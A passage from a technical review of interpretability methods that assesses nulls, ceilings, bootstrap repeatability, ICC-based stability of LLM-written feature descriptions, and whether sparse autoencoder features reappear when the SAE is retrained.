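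Some earlier results seem to contradict those of Heap and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, and that chess differs from language because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The chess result also fits the idea that random networks mainly preserve their input, since a fork depends on the positions of several pieces.

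*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding by Heap and colleagues as a reason to include random-model controls. A fair control for an abstract feature would probably compare it with random-model features that respond to a similar variety of tokens. Otherwise, single-word features, which are easy to describe, may set a null that is of little use for judging the abstract one.

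### Possible ceilings

The ceiling can matter as much as the null. The simulated unit of Yan and colleagues is again an example. It is active on 5% of inputs and detects 90% of the appearances of a concept present in 0.1% of inputs. Its accuracy is 0.9508, and an unrelated unit active equally often would score 0.9491. With a ceiling of 1, the rescaled score is 0.03. But the unit is active so much more often than the concept is present that its accuracy can't exceed 0.951. With that ceiling, the rescaled score is 0.89.

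The higher figure is appropriate for asking whether the unit detects the concept. A ceiling of 1 is better for asking whether the concept describes the unit, because the unit is active without the concept 98% of the time.

Labelling errors can also lower the ceiling. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a unit that tracks the concept perfectly still reaches an accuracy of only 0.95. Agreement between independent annotators gives a rough estimate of this limit, and people's accuracy in tests of usability can be adjusted in a similar way. The best score in the library would be a poor ceiling, because the winning concept would always get 1, even if the library contained nothing suitable.

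### Choosing the best of many concepts

When a method returns the best match from a library of concepts, the choice depends partly on chance. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 inputs and is unrelated to the unit. Its inverse AUC is 0.5 on average, but with so few positive inputs, the measured value has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Among 1,000 such concepts, if their errors are independent, the best will typically score just under 0.8.

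The null should therefore repeat the search for the best-matching concept. One can shuffle the unit's activations across inputs, score the whole concept library again, and keep the best score each time. If the average best score from shuffled data is 0.79, a score of 0.80 on the original data is no evidence that the unit represents the concept. Alternatively, one can choose the concept on some inputs and score it on others, so that a concept chosen by luck gains no advantage.

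Searching through units causes the same problem. For each concept, the probing test of Korznikov and colleagues picks the feature whose average activation differs most between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. They point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### A bound on the error

Yan and colleagues derive a guarantee that takes the size of the library into account. Let sim(*f*, *c*) be the similarity between unit *f* and concept *c* over the whole population of inputs, and sim(*f*, *c*; *D*) the value measured on the probing dataset *D*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

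$$\left|\mathrm{sim}(f,c;D)-\mathrm{sim}(f,c)\right| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)\quad\text{for every } c \in C$$

Here *r*(δ) is an error margin that a single concept exceeds with probability at most δ. Dividing δ by the number of concepts keeps the probability that any concept exceeds its margin to at most δ. For 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, each concept may exceed its margin with probability at most 0.00005.

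With *n* inputs and a concept present in a share ρ of them, the margins for accuracy and for the inverse AUC, which Yan and colleagues call AUROC, are

$$r_{\text{acc}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad r_{\text{AUC}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6. The margin for accuracy is √(10.6/20,000), or 0.023. The margin for the inverse AUC of a concept present in one input in 1,000 is √(10.6/19.98), or 0.73. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million inputs.

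IoU, recall and precision are calculated from only some of the inputs. The table uses the same simulated unit and the earlier definitions of recall and precision.

| Metric | Inputs that count | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All 10,000 | 0.023 |
| IoU | 501 with the unit active or the concept present | 0.10 |
| Recall | 500 with the unit active | 0.10 |
| Precision | 10 with the concept present | 0.73 |

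The bound also applies to the choice of concept. If every concept had the same margin *r*, the selected concept's score would be within 2*r* of the best in the library. The value of 2*r* is 0.046 for accuracy and 1.46 for the inverse AUC on rare concepts. The second value guarantees nothing, because scores only range from 0 to 1.

Accuracy can have a narrow margin of error and still fail to tell concepts apart. For the simulated unit, the difference in accuracy between an unrelated concept and one that it detects nine times out of ten is only 0.0017, much less than the margin of 0.023. Rescaling doesn't help, because it divides the error by the same number as the score.

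The formulas give worst-case errors, and actual errors are usually smaller. In 1,000 simulated datasets, Yan and colleagues found the same pattern for a rare concept, with much larger errors for precision and the inverse AUC than for IoU and recall. They have no formula for correlation or AUPRC, but in simulations those errors also shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of inputs.

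The bound requires a finite library and randomly sampled inputs. It therefore doesn't cover datasets that oversample strong activations, and |*C*| has no obvious value when a language model can write any description. The bound also covers only errors in the score, so a separate test is needed to check whether the same concept scores highest on a new sample. Yan and colleagues do this by resampling the dataset.

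### The calibrated concept profile

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method that starts from a named concept and measures every neuron's response to it. The concepts are elements of Python, such as the `for` loop, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code.

Wilam generates the inputs from a declared distribution. It lists what may vary around the concept, such as variable names, nesting, prompt length and neighbouring code, and how often each value occurs in 253,398 public Python files. The generator draws three sets of prompts:

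- Set A contains the concept in its normal role, for example `for` at the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same word in other roles, for example inside a comment, a string or a variable name.
- Set C contains ordinary Python code, chosen without regard to the concept.

The method reads each neuron at the first token of the concept. It uses set C to find the neuron's usual average μ₀ and spread σ₀ (its standard deviation) at the same kind of position, and converts each activation *x* to

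$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

There are 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and which fifth of the prompt the token is in. The neuron's entry in the profile is its average *z* on set A minus its average *z* on set B. If a neuron averages 0.9 on loops and 0.3 on the word "for" elsewhere, with a usual spread of 0.2 at both, its entry is 3. If its usual spread were 6, the same difference would give an entry of 0.1.

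Set B acts as a built-in null by removing the neuron's response to the word alone. Heap and colleagues found that this is largely what random networks preserve. The overall response size was about 6 on two untrained versions of OpenCoder, compared with 49 to 69 on trained ones.

To measure noise, Wilam draws sets A and B twice. Both batteries use the same eight basic code structures per concept but different surroundings, with 720 prompts in each set. The distance between the two resulting profiles is

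$$d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

where cos is their cosine similarity. This distance is the *twin unit*, and Wilam expresses other differences between profiles as multiples of it. At the median cosine of 0.986, *d* is 0.17. Two profiles with a cosine of 0.90 are 0.45 apart, or 2.7 twin units.

The researcher runs nine checks before using the profile for anything else. Only the two null tests can rule the profile out, and the other seven measure limits on what the researcher may claim.

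| Check | Result on the final pretraining checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Do both batteries give the same profile? | Median cosine 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a settled profile need? | Median 56 of 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | For eight statements, it affects more than 5% of neurons (49% for `for`) |
| Does the mix of surroundings matter? | Changing it moves the profile by a median of 2.3 twin units |
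| Are the error intervals wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 of 188 concepts |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring code? | No, for all eight statements tested |
| Null test: shuffle the labels A and B | Real profile is 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile (median) |
| Null test: compare two halves of one set | Real profile is 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile (median) |
| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | Moves the profile by at most 0.035 twin units |

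The null tests covered 31 concepts, and all 31 passed. The mismatch in neighbouring code is a more serious problem. The share of prompts containing a given neighbour was supposed to differ by at most 0.15 between sets A and B, but for the eight statements the largest difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Correcting this moved the profile of `for` by 2.95 twin units and the profile of `with` by 5.50, so the published profiles of both partly reflect other code that tends to appear nearby.

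Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries a concept's carriers. Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their members, and the carriers from the two batteries for `for` share 87.2%. These figures are a natural zero and top for the scale. The carriers of `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list, overlap by 25% to 27%, or about 0.25 after rescaling. OpenCoder uses different tokens for an indented `for` and one at the left margin. Their carriers overlap by 49%, or 0.56 after rescaling with the lower top for that comparison.

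If the ceiling is based on repeatability, a noisy measurement lowers it, and a small overlap can then get a high score. In an untrained model, the two batteries share only about 28% of carriers, so an overlap of 25% would rescale to 0.87.

Switching off the carriers tests whether the model uses them. At the end of pretraining, switching them off raised the loss on tokens that the concept's grammar determines by a median of 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) more than switching off random sets of the same size. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of 16 concepts, but larger than all 320 random sets for only eight.

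Wilam also followed the profiles through training, using 59 trained checkpoints that covered about two trillion tokens. In the series of checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, the typical profile moved by 8.56 twin units between early checkpoints and by 3.56 between later ones. Almost every change between checkpoints was larger than one twin unit, so the spacing of the checkpoints, not the noise, limits how precisely one can date a change. A trained probe was much less informative because its median accuracy rose from 0.65 on the untrained model to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, which left almost no room to show later changes.

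The checkpoints also show that rescaling can hide a fall in the raw response. Between the first trained checkpoint and the end of pretraining, the raw response to `for` fell by 48%, but in standardised units it rose by 5%. The neurons' usual spread had shrunk, so the same activation equalled more standardised units. Wilam therefore uses raw units for the size of a response and standardised units for identifying carriers. The choice of unit also affects which neurons are identified as carriers. With fewer kinds of position, the carrier sets overlapped with the original ones by a median of only 73% to 87%.

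Wilam lists several choices whose effects remain unmeasured:

- drawing more than two batteries, or batteries with different basic structures
- using real code instead of generated prompts
- dividing positions into kinds in other ways
- reading the neurons at another token
- reading longer prompts, attention heads or the residual stream
- taking the usual rates from public Python, when the model trained on 607 programming languages

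Using the same basic structures in both batteries matters most for the claims about noise. The twin unit captures only changes in the surroundings, and Wilam found it too small for error intervals, so those come from resampling the structures. Wilam has not tested the method on a second model.

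## Does the same unit get the same concept when the measurement is repeated?

A concept can score above every null on one probing dataset and still score below another concept on the next, so repeatability must be tested separately. If the concepts come from a fixed library, one can compare the top-scoring concept from each run. When a language model writes the descriptions, two runs rarely produce the same words, so it's easier to compare the scores.

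### Voting over resampled datasets

Yan and colleagues measure repeatability with the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by resampling the existing data. Their procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any method that returns one concept per unit.

1. Draw *n* inputs at random from the *n* inputs in the probing dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some inputs appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
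2. Run the labelling method on this resample and record the concept it returns.
3. Repeat both steps *K* times and count the votes for each concept.
4. Starting with the most popular concept, add concepts to a set *S* until they have at least *t* votes between them.

Suppose 100 resamples give 61 votes to "signage", 27 to "slogan", 8 to "merchandising" and 4 to other words. With *t* = 95, the set contains the first three concepts, which total 96 votes. If "signage" had received 97 votes, it would be the only member.

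A rare concept found in 10 of 10,000 images will usually appear between 4 and 17 times in a resample, and that variation can easily change which concept the unit is assigned.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to neurons in ResNet-50, with 100 resamples and a threshold of 95. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes returned abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one neuron. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses where in each image the neuron is active. The concept libraries may also matter, since words like "fostering" don't come from Broden, and labels can vary more between resamples when the library is larger. For further ResNet-50 examples, they gave both methods Broden's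 images and concepts.

They also compared the methods on two newer image networks, with these average results.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the top concept, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Votes for the top concept, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Concepts needed for 90% of votes, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Concepts needed for 90% of votes, Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

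Network Dissection is the more stable of the two methods on two networks but by far the less stable on the third. Its stability on one network is therefore weak evidence of its stability on another, so a local score should include a bootstrap result for the same network.

The test is fairly quick because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with Broden's 1,198 concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 resamples added 65 seconds. With 20,000 English words as the concepts instead, the run took 278 seconds before resampling, and the resamples added 349 seconds.

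### The coverage theorem and its assumptions

Yan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that *S* contains the right concept, *c\**, meaning the one in the library that is most similar to the unit over the whole population of inputs. The argument is about votes. The concepts in *S* have at least *t* of the *K* votes, so any concept outside it has at most *K* − *t*. With 100 resamples and a threshold of 95, *S* can miss *c\** only if *c\** wins five times or fewer. If each run picks a wrong concept with probability *p*, independently of the other runs, then

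$$P(c^* \in S)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\binom{K}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{K-i}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than *t* runs go wrong, which is the bound the argument supports. The printed theorem has a different sum, which gives no guarantee when every vote falls in *S*, and its proof ends with a third sum.

By this bound, *S* would contain the right concept with a probability of 94% even if a single run were wrong 90% of the time. But the bound rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

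Getting the same concept on every resample doesn't show that the concept is right, because the right one may be missing from the library. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a unit that detects them might be labeled "fire escape" every time.

Another assumption is that *c\** leads every other concept by some margin Δ. The theorem chooses *p* so that, with probability 1 − *p*, every measured score lies within Δ/2 of its true value, which ensures that *c\** has the highest measured score. With accuracy as the metric, 10,000 inputs and 1,000 concepts, a lead of 0.046 gives *p* = 0.05, but a lead of 0.039 gives a *p* of about 1, which guarantees nothing. For the simulated unit with a rare concept, the lead over an unrelated concept was only 0.0017, and reaching *p* = 0.05 would take more than 7 million inputs. The assumption is also hard to defend for a library of 20,000 common words,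 because many of them have a near-synonym with almost the same score.

The third assumption, that the runs are independent, is the least realistic. *p* describes a fresh sample from the population, whereas all the resamples come from one dataset and share its peculiarities. Suppose that one probing dataset in ten is so misleading that almost every resample of it picks the wrong concept, while the other nine almost always give the right one. A single run is then wrong about 10% of the time. The formula gives a coverage of almost 100%, but the real coverage is about 90%. More resamples don't help, because they can't add images that the original dataset lacks.

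It's therefore safer to read the votes as a measure of how much the label depends on which inputs are in the dataset. The threshold of 95 votes is not a 95% confidence level. A separately collected second dataset is a stronger test than any number of resamples, which is the idea behind Wilam's twin batteries.

### Repeating the scores of written descriptions

Van der Ben and colleagues ran the largest of these tests for descriptions written by language models. They scored SAE features from Pythia-160M, a small model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one, aiming for about 250 features from a single layer of each. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and normally wrote the descriptions. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

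| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (the mixed text collection used to train both SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub |
| Draw | Five random sets of 10 texts from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases |

Changing the corpus, the sample or the explainer produces a new description. The wording test changes only the phrasing and gives the scorer the same texts each time.

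Their main measure of repeatability is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much typical scores differ between features, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If the typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.20 instead, the ICC drops to 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

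The table gives their results for the four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity), with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
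| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing has little effect on simulation and detection, and detection also holds up well when the explainer changes. Fuzzing is poor in every row. A new random draw of texts, which ought to be a trivial change, leaves all four scores with poor repeatability. (True ICCs can't be negative under this definition, but estimates from data can be when the true value is close to zero.)

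A low ICC can occur because scores change a lot when the measurement is repeated, as with simulation, or because features score so similarly that even small changes can reorder them, as with detection. On Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores across features is only about 0.05 within a draw.

### Steady averages and unstable rankings

The average score can stay the same between runs even when every feature's score changes. Suppose that four features score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in one run and 0.3, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the next. The average is 0.6 both times, but the first feature has gone from best to worst. The measurement would look stable to someone comparing averages, even though picking the highest-scoring feature for steering or for a circuit would give a different feature each time.

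Van der Ben and colleagues measure this with *top-k overlap*. They take the *k* features with the highest scores in each of two runs, *A* and *B*, and compute

$$J_k = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two random lists of *k* features out of *N* overlap by about *k*/(2*N* − *k*). Dividing the observed overlap by this number gives the *lift*, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no more than expected by chance.

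When the texts were redrawn, the lift for the ten best features by simulation was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus. When only the wording changed, nine of the ten best features by detection on Pythia remained in the top ten, a lift of 42.9. The two explainers shared only one of their ten best features by detection on Pythia, a lift of 2.6, and three on Apertus, a lift of 6.1.

The last result seems to contradict detection's good ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85 across explainers. Tied scores probably explain part of the discrepancy. Detection scores yes-or-no answers on ten activating texts and ten others, so every score is a multiple of 0.05 and many features must tie. The top ten may then depend on how the software breaks ties. Detection needs more texts per feature to produce a meaningful ranking.

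The averages weren't always steady either.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The average simulation score of some 240 Pythia features varies by more than 0.6 between draws, but it should vary by only about 0.02 if each feature's texts were drawn independently. The average also rises and falls in the same draws for two unrelated models. Purity shows the same pattern. Something common to all features in a draw must be changing the scores, perhaps a random seed that picks the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts. The paper doesn't discuss this.

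The ICC used for draws counts a shift that affects all features equally as instability, so the near-zero values for simulation and purity may partly be an artifact of the experiment. Top-*k* overlap ignores such shifts but was still no better than chance for simulation, so the finding that rankings are unstable holds.

### Pipeline choices and SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether these scores can show that one SAE design is better than another. They compared three designs with everything else fixed, then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. In the main text, SAE design accounts for at most 11% of the variance. That maximum is for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounts for 50%. The appendix gives 15% and 46% for the same case. In both versions, the four pipeline choices together account for more of the variance than SAE design does,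 for every score on both models.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged from 0.657 to 0.678 across the three SAE designs and from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. Those ranges are fairly similar, yet in the appendix the corpus accounts for 60% of the variance and the design for 1%. The pipeline shares seem to include changes in the scores of individual features, whereas the design's share can only reflect differences in overall scores, because different SAEs have no features in common.

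The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact shares. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check, in which researchers repeat an evaluation several times, by default with new draws, and require an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2. None of the four scores reached that ICC across draws. The lift requirement is very lenient, because with 250 features and lists of ten, a single shared feature gives a lift of 2.6. Van der Ben and colleagues also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of activating texts and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability.

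Averaging over draws makes a score more repeatable, provided that its ICC is above zero. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, the average of *m* draws has an ICC of

$$\frac{m\,\rho}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

where ρ is the ICC for one draw. For detection on Pythia, ρ is 0.178, so it would take 14 draws to reach 0.75. On Apertus, ρ is 0.071, and it would take 40. Scoring each description on more than ten activating texts would be a simpler way to get much of the same benefit.

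These numbers apply to a narrow set of conditions. The study covers one layer of each model, texts of only 32 tokens, two explainers of similar ability and 100 to 267 features per test. It never changes the scorer. The results for wording may also be too favourable, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation and from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

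### Synonyms and similar wording

Bootstrap votes count only exact matches. If 40 of 100 resamples return "car", 35 "automobile", 15 "vehicle" and 10 "wheel", the top concept has 40% of the votes, although 90% of the labels describe vehicles. Other changes of label are clearly more serious. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on one neuron with between 100 and 50,000 images, and its label was "python", "reptiles" or "sculpture" depending on the number of images. A python is a reptile, but "sculpture" is compatible with neither of the other labels.

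Grouping labels by meaning would solve part of the problem, but it requires a similarity measure that scores unrelated labels near zero. Van der Ben and colleagues used a language model to turn descriptions into vectors and computed their cosine similarity. For Pythia, the average was 0.94 between paraphrases, 0.89 between draws, 0.85 between explainers and 0.84 between corpora, all of which they describe as high. However, one Apertus feature received descriptions with no obvious common concept, including titles and headings, passive constructions, and assembly language, and their average similarity was still 0.81. Seemingly unrelated descriptions can score well above zero, so an average of 0.84 between corpora may indicate very little agreement.

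Nearly identical descriptions can get very different scores. In five draws, one Pythia feature received almost the same description each time, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the description barely changed, the instability must come from the scoring. Part of it is probably the common shift described above, since the last two draws also had the lowest averages over all features.

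A better way to group labels is to treat each concept as a function of the input, as the formal definition does, and compare two concepts' values on the same inputs. "Car" and "automobile" would agree on nearly every image and count as one concept. "Python" and "reptiles" would partly agree. This also works for long descriptions if a language model supplies the values, though the model's mistakes will affect the comparison. The method can't distinguish two concepts that always occur together in the dataset, like lung opacity and one hospital's markings.

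### Changes between corpora

If a description changes when the corpus changes, the unit may really behave differently there. Van der Ben and colleagues found a Pythia feature that the explainer linked to bacteria on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia and computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. They suggest that the feature represents a broad idea of viruses or infection, and that each corpus reveals only part of it. A bootstrap on one corpus would miss this because it would keep producing the same partial description.

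Specialisation can't explain all the differences between corpora. The Pile and C4 both consist largely of general web text, yet van der Ben and colleagues report that the ten features with the best simulation scores on each overlapped less than expected by chance. Changing the corpus also changes the sample of texts, so any comparison between corpora includes the noise from drawing a new sample.

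Their examples also suggest that some descriptions may reflect the corpus more than the unit. On GitHub code, the explainer described one Pythia feature and two Apertus features as responding to assembly language, usually its comments. On the Pile, it described both Apertus features in terms of headings, titles and introductory text. Three examples are weak evidence, especially since the researchers chose them as illustrations. A useful control would be to give the explainer random texts from the same corpus and see whether it returns a similar description.

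Researchers can tell specialisation from noise by first repeating the measurement within each corpus. If the description varies as much within a corpus as between corpora, the change of corpus doesn't explain the variation. If the description is stable within each corpus but differs between them, the next test is to apply each description to the other corpus. For a unit that responds to bacteria on the Pile and to malware in code, each description will fail on the other corpus, but a description that covers both should pass. If no description covers both, researchers should report the score separately for each corpus.

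The choice of corpus also determines which units can be scored. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues examined, 258 were active on at least one text from the Pile, but only 215 on at least one from Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating texts would have excluded about half of the Apertus features. Anyone reporting a score for a set of units should therefore also report how many were never active, because leaving out inactive units would make the set look better described than it is.

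### Repeatable labels can be wrong

Van der Ben and colleagues say they studied *reliability*, whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and not *validity*, whether it measures what it should. For example, a procedure that labelled every unit "text" would be perfectly reliable even if most of those labels were wrong.

Realistic errors can be just as repeatable. He and colleagues discuss a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 described as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The feature did not activate on a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends". SAEExplainer described it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a list of such titles activated it more strongly than any text on record at Neuronpedia. "Hates" is a third-person verb, so GPT-5's description is reasonable, and GPT-5 could well produce it whenever it was given similar excerpts. That consistency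 would make the label look more trustworthy, even though the test with "checks", "signs" and "sends" casts doubt on it.

A high score doesn't rule out this kind of error either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features with description scores above 0.9 that didn't activate on any of the new texts generated to activate them. For three of these, the cause may be how the generated texts began. The paper also shows features that activated on at least 80% of their generated texts but had description scores of 0.6 or less. On inspection, most of these were interpretable.

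Reliability still limits validity. If the errors in a score are random, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A detection score from a single draw on Pythia has an ICC of 0.178, so its correlation with how well people understand the feature could be at most 0.42, even if detection were exactly the right thing to measure. Reliable units may also be easier to describe, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for features that reappear when an SAE is retrained. But if the explainer and the scorer misread a unit in the same way, the error isn't random, and only a new kind of input or a different judge will reveal it.

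## Do the units survive retraining?

The checks so far kept the unit fixed and repeated only the labelling. But an SAE feature comes from a training run that began from random weights. If someone retrains the SAE from a different random start, the new dictionary may contain nothing like the old feature. A label that won 100 of 100 votes would then describe one training run and perhaps nothing else. The claim that the network represents legal citations along their own direction is stronger than the claim that one SAE has a feature for them, because if it is true, we should expect a second SAE trained on the same activations to learn that direction too.

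### Matching features across runs

The features in an SAE have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run doesn't correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with a different partner so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Gerasimov and colleagues match each feature to its nearest neighbour, even if several features share one. The choice made little difference in their data, where the two methods produced almost the same set of matched features (an overlap of 0.978).

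Both studies count a pair as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Random directions would rarely be this close. In a space with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2's residual stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. Researchers set the threshold by hand, and it can differ between models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma.

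The *reappearance rate* of a feature is the share of other runs in which it finds a match. With *N* other runs, and $d_i$ as the feature's direction,

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if run *k* contains a match and 0 if it doesn't. A feature with matches in 57 of 95 other runs has a rate of 0.6. A reliable estimate requires many runs, because with only two other runs, a feature whose true rate is 0.5 has a 25% chance of having a match in both and looking perfectly stable.

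### 96 SAEs on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest activations on each token (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. All 96 used the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. The researchers call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By their figures, about four in ten features fall between these cut-offs, though they describe relatively few as lying in the middle. The features in between must have an average rate of roughly 0.6 to produce the overall mean. The first row below gives ranges because the paper reports two sets of shares for what appear to be the same settings.

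| | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 8–10% | 45–52% |
| Share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Unstable features tend to respond to spelling. One, for example, is described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a stable one responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

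To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either some stable features or four times as many unstable ones. They then measured how well the SAE could still rebuild GPT-2's activations, and how much GPT-2's next-token loss rose when it ran on the rebuilt activations. Switching off unstable features did much less damage on both measures. Stable features are active about 2.4 times as often, but switching off four times as many unstable features more than makes up for that difference.

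When the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features remained stable, though many still received descriptions with high scores. A high reappearance rate is therefore better evidence than a high description score that a feature depends on something GPT-2 learned.

More training helps only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already close to the reference. Description scores did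 not rise consistently with the amount of data, so a researcher could not have told from either measure that most of the features were still provisional.

### One plane, two sets of features

When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may still carry its information, divided differently among its features. In a two-dimensional example, the activations are points on a plane, spread evenly in all directions around the origin, and an SAE has to reconstruct each point by adding up feature vectors. Feature activations are never negative, so the SAE can't use a vector backwards and needs at least three vectors to cover the plane.

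Suppose one run learns arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. To reach a point one unit from the centre at 30 degrees, the first SAE adds 1.15 times its arrow at 0 degrees and 0.58 times its arrow at 120 degrees. The second adds 1.15 times its arrow at 60 degrees and 0.58 times its arrow at 300 degrees. Both reach the point exactly, with two active features and the same total activation. Over the whole sheet, the two sets are equally accurate and sparse, so which one an SAE learns depends on the random start. Every arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest arrow in the other run, a cosine of 0.5. By the usual rule, none of the three features reappears, even though both runs represent the same plane.

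Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs has this cause. They compared the subspaces (planes or their equivalents in more dimensions) spanned by the unstable features in different runs. The main directions of one run's subspace accounted for the unstable features in other runs almost as well as for those in the same run. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable features by their directions in one run worked about equally well in another.

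However, this shared region is much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large group of stable features. Any fixed subspace of 500 dimensions contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of a random direction. Runs would therefore agree to some extent by chance, so the comparison needs a chance level, as a description score does.

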